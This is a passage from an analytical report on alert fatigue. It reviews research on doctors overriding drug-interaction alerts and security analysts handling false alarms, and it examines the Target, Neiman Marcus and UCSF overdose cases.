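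Differences among doctors and patients explain part of the remaining variation in override rates. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 medication alerts of all kinds in an academic emergency department. Residents, doctors still in training, overrode 64% of their alerts, compared with 56% for faculty. Doctors overrode 69% of alerts for the least severely ill patients and 57% for the most severely ill. These gaps are small compared with the differences between studies. Departments can differ more. Poly and colleagues list a study in which doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on general wards.

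Villa Zapata and colleagues add that many studies were short. Half collected data for less than a year, and one for only four days. The smallest study in their table had 85 alerts. The table does not list which publisher's database produced each study's alerts, so it cannot be used to compare how often doctors override different databases' warnings.

### When an override follows the advice

An override means the order went ahead, but the doctor may still have done what the alert recommended. Many interactions can be managed by checking a blood level or lowering a dose. In Medina, physicians gave "will monitor as recommended" as the reason for 33% of overrides and "will adjust the dose as recommended" for another 27.1%. If they did as they said, about six in ten of the overridden alerts may have served their purpose.

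When doctors override an alert with a reason such as "will monitor", the records rarely show whether they did. Poly and colleagues found no confirmation in the studies they reviewed that these doctors had monitored the patient. They give the example of digoxin, a heart drug, which can cause serious harm if nobody checks its level after the patient starts verapamil, a drug for blood pressure and heart rhythm. Villa Zapata and colleagues share this concern, particularly about outpatients, because clinics have less opportunity than hospitals to follow up. "Will monitor" is also a convenient answer for a doctor who only wants to close the alert.

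### Whether the overrides were wrong

Researchers have to read the patient's chart to find out whether an override was justified. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists, physicians or nurses wrote criteria for each type of alert, using guidelines and clinical experience. They then applied the criteria to a sample of overrides and settled disagreements by discussion. Reviewers who worked independently agreed very well, with kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). High agreement shows that the reviewers applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria themselves could still be too lenient or too strict.

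The largest of these studies in outpatient care, *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* by Nanji and colleagues, covered 157,483 medication alerts on about two million orders. Clinicians overrode just over half of the alerts. According to the National Academy of Medicine's summary of the study, reviewers judged 53% of the overrides appropriate, from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for allergy alerts.

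The figure for interaction alerts in that study is uncertain. Poly and colleagues list it as 12%, the same as for kidney alerts. But Slight and colleagues, several of whom were also on the Nanji team, studied interaction overrides in outpatient practices over the same period, 2009 to 2011, and judged 68.2% appropriate. A gap that wide points to either a copying error or very different criteria, so the 12% should not be used as evidence until someone checks it against the original study.

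Slight and colleagues took the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and reviewed eight overrides from each, 496 in all. Heavy overriders may be careless, or they may see patients who set off many irrelevant alerts, so the result may not hold for other clinicians. Of the 158 overrides judged inappropriate, about 28% carried a risk of sharp falls in blood pressure, 22% a risk of serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of a chemical messenger in the nervous system), and 16% a risk of heart damage.

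Nanji and colleagues later studied hospital inpatients. Poly and colleagues report that clinicians in that study overrode 68.2% of interaction alerts, and that reviewers judged 62% of those overrides appropriate. Reviewers judged 98% of overrides appropriate for warnings that a patient was already taking the same drug, and 96.5% for allergy warnings. By the reviewers' standard, doctors were rarely wrong to dismiss duplicate and allergy alerts, but more than a third of their interaction overrides were mistakes.

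Wong and colleagues studied intensive care, where patients take many drugs at once. Clinicians overrode 91.9% of drug-interaction alerts from 2016 and 2017, and reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. The same clinicians overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, so they were evidently still able to read a warning and change an order.

Some of the most extreme results come from small or unusual samples. Poly and colleagues report that between 0% and 84% of interaction overrides were appropriate, depending on the study. The study that found 0% included only 15 overridden interaction alerts, according to Villa Zapata and colleagues. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that between 3.2% and more than 90% of overrides were inappropriate. The lower figure matches the teaching hospital with the "very severe" alerts, where pharmacists recommended a change in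 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Doctors there accepted 79.2% of these recommendations, although they had already overridden the software's warnings about the same orders.

### Counting the useful alerts that doctors lost

Clinicians who accept few alerts can miss most of the useful ones even when 82% of their overrides are appropriate. The published figures allow a rough calculation. If clinicians override 92 of 100 alerts and 82% of those overrides are appropriate, they accept 8 alerts, rightly dismiss 75 and wrongly dismiss 17. Assuming that every accepted alert deserved acceptance, 25 of the 100 alerts were useful, and clinicians dismissed 17 of those, or about two thirds.

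The table applies the same arithmetic to five sets of interaction alerts. The first comes from Slight and colleagues, the second from the inpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, the third and fourth from two intensive care studies by Wong and colleagues, and the fifth from the teaching hospital, where a pharmacist's recommendation counts as a verdict of "inappropriate".

| Setting | Accepted, per 100 alerts | Rightly dismissed | Wrongly dismissed | Share of useful alerts lost |
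|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, 2009–2011 | 40 | 41 | 19 | 32% |
| Hospital inpatients, 2009–2012 | 32 | 42 | 26 | 45% |
| Intensive care, 2009–2011 | 44 | 47 | 9 | 17% |
| Intensive care, 2016–2017 | 8 | 75 | 17 | 67% |
| Teaching hospital, "very severe" alerts, 2019–2021 | 12 | 85 | 3 | 19% |

The last two rows have similar override rates, 92% and 88%, but clinicians overrode about two thirds of the useful alerts in the first and about a fifth in the second. In the two intensive care studies, reviewers judged nearly the same share of overrides appropriate, 84% in the earlier study and 82% in the later one. But the override rate rose from 56% to 92%, so the share of useful alerts that clinicians overrode rose from about one in six to two in three. Between the two studies, the hospital replaced its own software with a commercial system that produced about five times as many alerts.

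These estimates come from samples and could be off for several reasons. In the later intensive care study, reviewers judged only selected kinds of interaction, while the override rate covers all of them. Pharmacists who comment on an order may use a higher bar than researchers with written criteria, which would make the teaching hospital look better than it was. Doctors also sometimes follow a useless alert and change an order that was fine. If that happened often, fewer of the accepted alerts were useful, and the table understates the share of useful alerts lost.

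### Harm after an inappropriate override

The main evidence that wrongly dismissed alerts hurt patients comes from the same intensive care work. According to Poly and colleagues, Wong and colleagues found 16.5 adverse drug events (injuries caused by a drug) per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones, counting both definite and possible events. For interaction alerts alone, the figures were 11.4 and 2.0. Patients also stayed in intensive care 2.25 days longer after an inappropriate override. An earlier study, cited by Villa Zapata and colleagues, found adverse event rates of 9.4% after inappropriate overrides and 4.3% after appropriate ones.

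The gap shows that the reviewers' judgments reflect real danger, since the overrides they judged inappropriate were followed by more injuries. It doesn't show how many injuries doctors would have prevented by accepting the alerts. Estimating that would require a comparison with similar patients whose doctors accepted them, and the alternative drugs could have had side effects of their own. Sicker patients may both get riskier prescriptions and suffer more injuries, and adjusting for age and severity of illness removes only part of that problem. Even among the inappropriate interaction overrides, about 89 in 100 led to no injury that the researchers could find, so a doctor who makes such a mistake will usually see nothing go wrong.

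### Whether the alerts help patients

Randomized trials can answer the question that chart reviews leave open by comparing patients whose clinicians get interaction alerts with similar patients whose clinicians do not. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) searched for such studies from 1990 to the end of 2024. They found seven randomized trials and one prospective cohort study, with 43,413 patients in total, which is very little evidence for software that nearly every American hospital runs.

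They reported most results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome with and without alerts, so that 1 means no difference. The ratio for changes in prescribing was 2.08 (confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27), so the alerts probably did influence what clinicians ordered. The ratio for the adverse interactions that the alerts were meant to prevent was 0.86 (0.56 to 1.34), which is consistent with a worthwhile reduction in harm, no effect, or a moderate increase. Death was rare, at 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the alerts save lives. In one study patients went home three hours earlier, which Holbrook and colleagues call minor and possibly irrelevant.

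The intensive care figures help explain why an effect would be hard to detect. Clinicians accepted about 8 of every 100 interaction alerts. If each acceptance lowered the patient's risk of injury from 11.4% (the rate after inappropriate overrides) to 2.0% (the rate after appropriate overrides), 100 alerts would prevent about 0.75 injuries, even among these unusually high-risk patients. A trial would need tens of thousands of alerts to measure a benefit that small reliably, and a similar trial in primary care would need more.

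AHRQ was more favorable about medication alerts of all types in electronic ordering systems, concluding that they reduce medication errors, with moderate strength of evidence, and adverse drug events, with low strength. The support for both conclusions is weaker than the wording suggests, because most of the studies compared a hospital before and after it introduced the software, with no control group. Many also compared electronic ordering with paper prescribing. Electronic orders are legible and complete whether or not an alert appears, so part of the improvement may not come from the alerts.

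AHRQ relied most on a meta-analysis limited to randomized trials and studies that tracked results over time. The odds ratio was 0.74 for medication errors (interval 0.31 to 1.79) and 0.24 for adverse drug events (interval 0.04 to 1.50). Neither result was statistically significant. The evidence was firmer for improved systems compared with standard ones, with odds ratios of 0.85 for errors and 0.82 for adverse events and both intervals below 1. The improvements included barcodes and closer monitoring by pharmacists, so the reductions cannot be attributed to better alerts alone.

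Decision support has shown clear benefits in individual studies. Researchers in one emergency department alternated between periods with the decision support on and off. Adverse drug events affected 3.4% of patients when it was on and 7.1% when it was off. AHRQ still rated the strength of the evidence from emergency departments as very low because the studies differed so much.

Researchers have also tended to measure benefits and harms separately. Some studies count errors prevented, while others count overrides, fatigue and new mistakes the software introduces, usually in different hospitals with different systems. AHRQ concludes that this makes the net benefit difficult to estimate. O'Sullivan and colleagues found the same gap in the literature on interaction alerts, where only five of the 44 studies they reviewed assessed any clinical outcome.

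## How security analysts handle floods of false alarms

A doctor usually decides alone what to do about a drug alert, but an alarm in a SOC may pass through several programs and people before anyone acts on it, and it can get lost at any step.

### The path of an alarm

Sensors produce the raw alerts. Some inspect network traffic, while others, such as antivirus programs, run on individual computers. Many look for the signatures of known attacks, such as the address of a malicious server. Firewalls, web servers and operating systems add their own logs. The SIEM converts these alerts and logs to a common format and applies rules to detect suspicious combinations. A rule might raise an alarm when someone fails fifty times to log in to an account and then succeeds from an unfamiliar address. The SIEM then ranks its alarms by priority.

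SOC staff write many of these rules themselves. They told Alahmadi and colleagues that they choose which threats to look for, learn what normal network activity looks like, and adjust thresholds when a rule fires too often. They trusted alarms they had designed more than alarms from commercial sensors, which often came with a one-sentence description and no access to the logic that triggered them.

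Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, describe the usual division of labor. Tier 1 analysts watch for alarms and investigate them first. They close each alarm or, if it is beyond their skills or responsibility, escalate it to Tier 2. Tier 2 analysts determine which systems an attack has affected and how far it has spread. They can block the activity, disable a user account, keep watching for more evidence, or escalate again. In large organizations, further tiers search for attackers who have set off no alarm and test the defenses. Lower tiers are under more pressure to finish quickly, so the least experienced analysts make the fastest decisions. If one of them closes a real alarm, more experienced analysts may never see it.

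Some SOCs have no tiers. The staff of one in-house SOC in the Alahmadi study shared a room of about eight meters by six, where an analyst unsure about an alarm could turn around and ask the manager. Firms that monitor many customers rely more on playbooks, which are written procedures for each kind of alarm. Their analysts also have a reason to pass doubtful alarms on to customers, because missing an attack could make them look incompetent or bring a fine. An engineer at one such firm said most analysts were afraid not to report an alarm, which leaves the customer to sort out the false ones.

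### Where the "99%" comes from

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners online, then interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs. Five of the SOCs monitored other organizations' networks, and five were in the UK. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently flagged security events that had not happened, and two disagreed.

The 99% in the paper's title is an estimate by a lead analyst at a British monitoring firm, not a count of alarms. He added that his team still had to look at the false positives. Survey respondents who gave figures for their own work differed widely. One said that 1 in every 100 alerts investigated was an actual threat, and another said 50 in every 200.

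The more useful finding is that some interviewees distinguished plain false alarms from benign triggers, such as the accurate alerts about outdated Java. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers. The evidence for this is thin, because the interviewee who said benign triggers were so common worked in Bulgaria, at a different SOC from the lead analyst, and the paper doesn't break down the lead analyst's alarms.

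The two problems need different remedies. If a rule describes an attack badly, someone can rewrite the rule. If the rule is right, the analyst needs to know more about the organization. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before discovering that the customer had recently bought that company, which they could not have learned from a better rule. Another analyst was misled when a customer's network went quiet on Fridays because its staff worked a different week.

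### Four years of alerts at one SOC

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a 2024 paper by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reports counts from a working SOC rather than impressions like these. The SOC has a staff of nine and protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, which has more than 17,000 active users. The researchers obtained 115.6 million alerts that one network monitoring tool, Zeek, raised between April 2018 and July 2022, along with the SOC's investigation reports on all 11 successful attacks it discovered in that period.

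Zeek raised about 135,000 alerts a day until August 2020. From December 2020, after the team improved its rules, it raised about 25,000 a day. By then the SOC also had a system that automatically blocked the sources of some alerts. Yang and colleagues analyzed the causes of alerts only for this second period, which covers 14.4 million alerts over 578 days. The table combines their counts with a calculation of the alerts left for people after automatic blocking.

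| Cause | All alerts | Share | Left after automatic blocking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempts | 3,948,645 | 27.37% | 0 | 0% |
| Harmless triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.91% | about 4,531,000 | 57% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% | 3,422,763 | 43% |
| Total | 14,429,534 | 100% | about 7,955,000 | 100% |

If failed attempts count as real events, at least 27% of the alerts at this SOC were true. If only successful attacks count, about one alert in 13,000 was true. Even that rate was raised by one unusually noisy attacker, since three attacks produced the 1,114 alerts and one of them produced 1,101. Without that attacker, 13 alerts in 14.4 million would have pointed to a successful attack, or about one in a million. Axelsson had predicted this kind of result from the rarity of intrusions.

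The percentages for the other categories are approximate. The researchers recognized a failed attempt only when the automatic system had blocked it, so the 3.4 million unknown alerts probably include more attempts. To find harmless triggers, they reviewed every type of alert with two of the SOC's analysts and counted only cases with clear evidence. About 2.7 million of these triggers came from outside firms that the center had brought in to test its defenses. Another 2.6 million were mostly Zeek's reports of its own logging failures, which are unrelated to anyone's behavior on the network. Leaving those out lowers the share of harmless triggers from 49% to about 31%.

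Yang and colleagues did not count faulty alarms separately. Any faulty alarms would be among the unknown ones, so they made up at most 24% of the total, a smaller share than the harmless triggers. The data from this SOC support what the Bulgarian interviewee said from experience.

About 13,800 alerts a day remained after automatic blocking. If all nine staff had worked eight hours every day and done nothing else, each would have had about 19 seconds per alert, so they must have closed most alerts in bulk or skipped them. The study did not measure the analysts' attention, so it cannot show whether they became less responsive over time.

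It does describe one real attack from the analysts' side. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker got into a database server through a username that had no password. Zeek raised no alert at the break-in. Two minutes later the attacker began using the server to scan other computers, and over the next three and a half hours Zeek raised 1,101 alerts. The average computer on the network set off 0.14 alerts in four hours. Even so, an analyst did not cut the server off until 7:11. Fatigue could explain the delay, but so could thin night staffing. The SOC operates around the clock, but across the two decades of reports it discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning.

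This SOC had far too many alerts, yet Zeek detected only seven of the 11 successful attacks. Account owners reported two of the others, and the SOC learned of the remaining two through other people or tools. An attacker who logs in with a stolen password and copies a few files looks much like a researcher working from abroad.

### Whether false alarms are a major problem

Kokulu and colleagues interviewed eight analysts and ten managers from six industries, and 15 of the 18 did not see false positives as a major issue. They write in the paper's introduction that none of the 18 did, but their detailed results give the figure as 15. The most common complaint was poor visibility, meaning SOC staff did not know which devices were on the network they were defending.

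All the participants said they corrected false positives by hand as they came across them, and one manager thought his team was good at it. Another said he could eliminate every false positive through tuning, but would then miss some real attacks.

Managers and analysts disagreed more about other issues. The table shows the percentage of those who answered the question in each group who raised each problem.

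| Problem | Analysts | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Too little automation | 33% | 78% |
| Slow response | 20% | 50% |
| Malfunctioning tools | 38% | 67% |
| Poor measures of performance | 50% | 10% |
| Too many false positives | 13% | 20% |

With groups this small, one person's answer shifts a figure by ten points or more, but the gaps on automation and performance measures are wide enough to take seriously. Managers wanted automation to speed up response. One analyst thought management cared more about automation than about the work itself and got lower quality as a result, and another did not fully trust automation because of false positives. Managers also tracked numbers such as tickets per analyst and average time to close an incident. Analysts objected that these numbers were poor measures of security and mainly made the SOC look as if it was improving. A count of closed tickets, for example,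 does not distinguish careless closures from careful ones.

The two interview studies seem to contradict each other, but the researchers asked different questions. Alahmadi and colleagues asked whether false positives were frequent, and Kokulu and colleagues asked whether they were a major problem. An analyst who can dismiss most alarms quickly can say yes to the first and no to the second. The samples also differed. Thirteen of the 18 people in the Kokulu study worked in internal SOCs, where staff can change the rules and ask colleagues about odd traffic, whereas most SOCs in the Alahmadi study served outside customers who might withhold network diagrams or logs. Both teams recruited largely through contacts and referrals, so neither sample represents the industry.

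People may also stop seeing false alarms as a problem because they have become used to them. An interview cannot distinguish an analyst who dismisses alarms quickly and correctly from one who has stopped looking. Telling them apart requires testing their decisions against known answers.

### Correct decisions with weak explanations

Moosmann and colleagues did this with the 12 analysts who judged six past alarms from their own network, including the blocked connection to an attacker's server. Each analyst had to classify every alarm as true or false and explain why in writing. Of the 72 decisions, 60 were correct, or 83%. Only 23 of the 60 came with a sound explanation. (Moosmann and colleagues give 22 in their summary, but their results for each analyst add up to 23.)

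| Case | Correct answer | Correct decisions, out of 12 | Sound explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for weaknesses | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' outgoing traffic | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | Real | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connection checks | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated WiFi transmissions | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script on a computer | Real | 10 | 4 |

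The 83% score is less impressive than it sounds, because four of the six alarms were false and someone who answered "false alarm" every time would have scored 67%. On the two real alarms, the analysts missed the threat in five of 24 decisions, calling the alarm false four times and leaving one answer blank. Security software had already stopped both threats, so these mistakes would have done little immediate harm. The sample of 24 decisions is also too small to give a reliable miss rate.

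Eleven analysts correctly judged the alarm about the developers' traffic false, but only one could explain that a firewall rule allowed it. Some participants confirmed that they had simply felt the activity was normal. That feeling may come from real experience of the network, but an attacker who imitates normal traffic could produce it too. The three participants with the best explanations compared several fields in the logs with the company's database of its computers. One of the weakest participants finished in 18 of the 30 minutes, was very confident, and did not check details such as addresses and domains. Years of experience did not predict good explanations.

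Many participants complained of missing information, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts had trouble finding and organizing this information under time pressure. The Windows checks, for instance, involved 31,518 logged events, and the one useful clue was the name of a Microsoft domain.

The analysts may have understood more than they wrote. They had about five minutes per case and may have had little practice at explaining decisions in writing. The coders, one of whom had worked closely with the SOC, rejected explanations such as "everything is normal" as useless to a colleague. That is a sensible standard for a handover note, but an analyst can fail to meet it and still have good grounds for a decision. However, the analysts knew they were in a test, with six alarms and a fair chance that some were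 real. They might look less carefully on an ordinary shift, when almost every alarm is harmless.

Moosmann and colleagues found only one earlier study with a similar design. Its four analysts judged ten alarms each, and 36 of the 40 decisions were correct. They took a median of ten minutes per alarm, partly because they had to think aloud. Neither that study nor Moosmann and colleagues' own measured fatigue, because neither tested analysts after hundreds of false alarms in a row. Both show what analysts can do with a few alarms and a few minutes for each.

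### Why surveys by security vendors are weak evidence

Security vendors often publish surveys reporting that SOCs receive thousands of alerts a day and leave many uninvestigated. The claims are plausible, but the surveys are poor evidence for the size of the problem because the vendors usually sell products that promise to reduce alerts, so they profit from alarming results.

The larger problem is that respondents rarely share a definition of an alert. Zeek merges many scans from one source into a single alert. When Yang and colleagues undid the merging, 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million. Two managers with identical networks could therefore truthfully report volumes that differ by a factor of three. The term "uninvestigated" is just as ambiguous. At the Illinois SOC, the automatic system handled 45% of alerts without an analyst. A survey could count those as ignored, although blocking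 them automatically was a sensible policy.

Respondents also answer from memory, and their answers depend on their position. In the Kokulu study, an analyst called the SOC's reports ambiguous, while the analyst's manager thought they were in perfect condition. Many industry surveys, including one that Erbacher cites, question executives, who are further from the alarms than analysts or their managers. Surveys can show that people feel overloaded, but counting unread alerts requires the SOC's own records, and someone must also check which of those alerts mattered.

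### Attackers adapt, and the truth comes late

Analysts and doctors both spend much of their time dismissing warnings that are accurate but useless to them. Warfarin and ibuprofen interact the same way every year, but attackers change the addresses and domains that security signatures look for. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that such signatures soon become unreliable. Some signature writers respond by making them broader, which causes more false alarms.

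Attackers can also exploit the way a SOC handles alarms. Yang and colleagues examined attacks that the Illinois SOC had been slow to discover, most of them from before 2011. In some, the attackers launched a flood of traffic to distract staff from the real break-in. In others, they scanned the network extremely slowly, or their malware lay dormant for a while. Unlike a hospital that switches off a useless drug warning, a SOC that silences a noisy rule has to worry that someone will take advantage of the gap, which is one reason its staff put up with rules they dislike.

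It also takes longer in a SOC than in a hospital to learn whether a dismissal was right. For a drug alert, a pharmacist can read the patient's chart and apply written criteria, and independent reviewers mostly agree. At the Illinois SOC, nearly a quarter of the alerts remained unexplained after researchers and analysts had worked through them, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these could include unnoticed attacks. Investigations of 28 known attacks took 53 days on average, and one took 253 days. Only 54% of the reports state when the attack began. The center deletes its detailed connection records after two years, so some questions can no longer be answered.

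Doctors often get no feedback either, since most wrongly dismissed interaction warnings lead to no detectable injury. But researchers can reconstruct those cases afterward and estimate how often doctors were wrong. A SOC's list of real attacks includes only the ones somebody discovered. Zeek caught seven of the 11 known attacks in Illinois, or 64%, but any undiscovered attacks would lower that figure, and nobody can tell from the SOC's records how many there were.

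## Ignored warnings in the 2013 Target breach and similar cases

When an attack becomes public, investigators know what to search the logs for, and sometimes they find alerts that analysts passed over. The usual example is the American retailer Target. In late 2013 thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers from its stores, although its security software had raised several alerts about their malware.

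### The Target breach by date

The fullest official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the majority staff wrote for the chairman, John D. Rockefeller IV. The staff relied on press reports and analyses by outside security firms and did not examine Target's computers. They cautioned that the full story might have to wait for Target's own forensic examination. Target's chief financial officer confirmed some of the dates in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* (Mulligan, 2014).

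| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| November 12 | The attackers enter Target's network. |
| November 15–28 | They try out card-stealing malware on a small number of cash registers. |
| Around November 28 | Target's Symantec antivirus software detects malicious behavior on a server. |
| November 30 | Most registers now have the malware. On the same server, the attackers install three variants of a second program, which moves stolen data out of the network. FireEye, Target's malware detection system, raises alerts. |
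| December 2 | Stolen data begins to leave the network. |
| December 2–3 | The attackers update the second program just before midnight and again just after. FireEye raises alerts both times. |
| December 12 | The Justice Department tells Target about suspicious activity on cards used in its stores. |
| December 15 | Target confirms the intrusion and removes the malware from nearly all its US registers. |
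| December 19 | Target announces the breach, a day after the journalist Brian Krebs reported it. |

The malware was copying card data by November 27, but the copies stayed inside Target's network until December 2. If the company had cleaned the server on November 30, the thieves might have gotten no card data. A response on December 3 would still have reduced the loss, since data kept leaving the network for about two weeks.

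The thieves also took names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses belonging to up to 70 million people. Mulligan testified that at least 12 million people were in both groups, so there were at most 98 million victims. The often-quoted figure of 110 million counts the overlap twice.

### What the analysts received

FireEye labeled the threat "malware.binary", a generic name that does not identify the program or its purpose, but the alerts included the addresses of the servers where the thieves planned to send the data. FireEye could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it to.

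All of this comes from a Bloomberg Businessweek article whose sources, the Star Tribune pointed out, were mostly anonymous. According to iTnews' *Target warned about detected malware ahead of breach*, a person who had consulted on the investigation described the alert, and two people who had audited FireEye's role said the deletion feature had been disabled. The Businessweek article also reported that Target's security specialists in Bangalore, India, noticed the alerts and notified colleagues in Minneapolis, who did not act. If so, the first people to read the alerts did their job, and the failure came after they passed the warning on.

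Two outside consultants who had worked with FireEye thought the lack of response was understandable. They said that security staff rarely get excited about generic alerts, which carry little information, and that Target probably received hundreds of them a day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*. They were guessing about Target, and at least one of them worked for another security company. Reuters' *Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber breach* (2014) also reports their explanation for why the deletion feature was disabled. They said the vast majority of customers turned it off because it sometimes mistook harmless data for malware and could halt a company's email and web traffic. The detector's false alarms may therefore be why the decision was left to a person.

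Mulligan gave the only official figures on the workload. Target logged more than a billion activities a day, and its software narrowed them to a few hundred events for the SOC, whose staff opened dozens of cases a day. A few hundred is far fewer than the roughly 13,800 alerts a day left for people at the Illinois SOC. At five minutes each, 300 events would take 25 hours, or about three analysts' shifts. How heavy that load was depends on the size of the team, which Mulligan did not give.

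After the Businessweek article, a Target spokesperson said that a small amount of the intruders' activity had reached the security team, which evaluated it and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Target missed important warnings before security breach*. Mulligan repeated this in his testimony two weeks later. Neither named the alerts in question, so outsiders cannot be sure that the team evaluated the FireEye alerts of November 30. Target concedes a mistake in this account, but the account also suits the company, since misjudging a warning sounds better than ignoring it.

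The Senate staff wrote only that Target's staff could possibly have taken the alert for a false positive if the system was alarming often, and they had no evidence about how often it did. Others drew firmer conclusions. Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, argued that detection had worked and that Target had botched its response, though he added that his own new company sold a remedy for this problem. Senator Richard Blumenthal blamed management and suggested poor training or complacency. The few facts that Target confirmed are compatible with overload, bad judgment and bad management.

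### Other failures in the same breach

The Senate staff organized their analysis around the "kill chain", a model that researchers at the defense company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. It divides an attack into steps, from gathering information to stealing the data. The attacker has to complete every step, while the defender only has to block one. The staff identified four main failures at Target, and only two were unanswered alerts. They and the senators also discussed these weaknesses:

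- **A contractor's security.** The attackers got in with a login stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a small refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania with remote access for billing and paperwork. Investigators told Krebs that Fazio used a free anti-malware program that did not monitor its computers in real time.
- **Weak login checks.** A former vendor manager at Target said that the company rarely asked low-level contractors for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.
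- **Weak network separation.** The attackers somehow moved from the outer part of the network, which contractors could reach, to the registers.
- **A default account.** They may have moved around by using a standard account name built into an IT management program.
- **Unrestricted outgoing traffic.** The card data left unencrypted, and at least one of the servers receiving it was in Russia. A list of approved destinations could have stopped the transfer.
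- **Old card technology.** Target's Canadian stores escaped the breach. Canada required cards with chips, and the malware could not have captured the same information from a chip transaction.

Target disputed the point about network separation. In the hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015), Mulligan said it was his understanding that the company had proper separation in place. An assessment two months before the attack had found that Target met the card industry's standards, which cover network separation. But Mulligan could not explain how the intruders had crossed from one part of the network to the other, and his written testimony listed better separation among the improvements Target was making.

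Visa also published warnings in April and August 2013 about attacks on retailers with this type of malware. The Wall Street Journal reported that Target's security staff had raised misgivings about the registers before the breach. Mulligan told the senators that the company's several data security teams reported to different executives.

If blocking any one step would have stopped the theft, then the breach happened because Target ignored its alerts, but also because Target let a refrigeration contractor's password open the way to its registers. A kill chain analysis is also bound to turn up missed opportunities, because the analyst asks at every step what the defender could have done, without ranking the answers by cost or by how reasonable they would have seemed in November 2013.

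### Sixty thousand alarms at Neiman Marcus

Businessweek reported a similar case at the luxury department store chain Neiman Marcus three weeks before its article on Target. Hackers spent more than eight months in the company's computers and set off about 60,000 security alerts, according to GigaLaw's *Neiman Marcus Hackers Set Off 60,000 Alerts* (2014). The count came from a 157-page internal analysis, and the hackers stole hundreds of thousands of card details, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Neiman Marcus attackers set off 60,000 alerts but went unnoticed* (2014). There were so many alerts because the registers automatically deleted the card-stealing software every day and the hackers had to keep reloading it.

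Most of the 60,000 alarms must have repeated the same message about the same program, so they were far fewer than 60,000 separate chances to catch the thieves. A system that merged the repeats would have shown something closer to one warning that came back every day for months.

In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Neiman Marcus missed 60,000 alerts about card hack*, a spokeswoman defends the company by saying the alerts made up about 1% or less of the daily log entries over almost three months. That is about 670 alerts a day, which would be 1% of 67,000 entries. Even 1% is a high share compared with the Illinois SOC, where one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack. If everything else in the Neiman Marcus log was harmless, someone who opened entries at random would have found the attack about once in every hundred tries.

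It is also unclear whether anyone read these entries. Dissent (2014), in *Target ignored its own warning system*, a post on a pseudonymous writer's data-breach blog, says that staff saw the alarms and considered them false positives. According to Gizmodo's *Neiman Marcus Missed 60,000 Alerts*, the spokeswoman explained that the malware had almost the same name as the official payment software, which made suspicious activity hard to tell from a false positive. The similar name could mislead someone who looked at an entry, but it made no difference if nobody opened the log, and an unread entry is not really an alert. Neiman Marcus's software could have blocked the malware automatically, but the company had turned that feature off, as Target had.

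### An antibiotic overdose in San Francisco

In July 2013, a 16-year-old patient at a children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, swallowed 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. The overdose caused a seizure, but he recovered. Robert Wachter, who ran the university's division of hospital medicine according to UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows* (2015), interviewed the people involved and reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

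The doctor wanted a dose of 160 milligrams, which is one tablet. But for children under 40 kilograms, the ordering software defaulted to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, according to EyeWorld, an ophthalmology magazine that retold the case. So the software multiplied the 160 by the patient's weight. The result of 38½ tablets implies that he weighed about 38.5 kilograms, just under the cutoff.

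Several people and one machine then let the order through:

1. The software showed the doctor, a pediatrics resident, a dose alert when she signed the order. Wachter writes that she had dozens of unfinished tasks and took it for another annoying alert. She had reason to, because the same software objected even when a feverish child got Tylenol every four hours, according to an extract from the book in O'Reilly's *The Doctor*.
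2. A pharmacist processed the order despite the alerts, which did not distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015).
3. A robot in the pharmacy packed all 38½ tablets. In a passage of the book that the blog Rough Type quotes, a hospital pharmacist explains that technicians only sorted the robot's packages by destination, and that the hospital had eliminated a step at this point.
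4. A nurse gave the patient the tablets.

In GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), Wachter recounts asking the nurse what she had been thinking. She answered that she had thought "what a good kid he is to take all of these pills," then stopped and began to cry. Wachter says that by then she knew it was crazy, but at the time the patient had seemed cooperative.

Of the three cases, this one provides the strongest evidence of alert fatigue, because someone asked the staff why they acted as they did. The doctor's explanation is close to the textbook description of the problem. But she gave it after the overdose, when she had good reason to search her memory for a cause. The wrong default unit and the missing pharmacy check also contributed.

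### What cases chosen by outcome leave out

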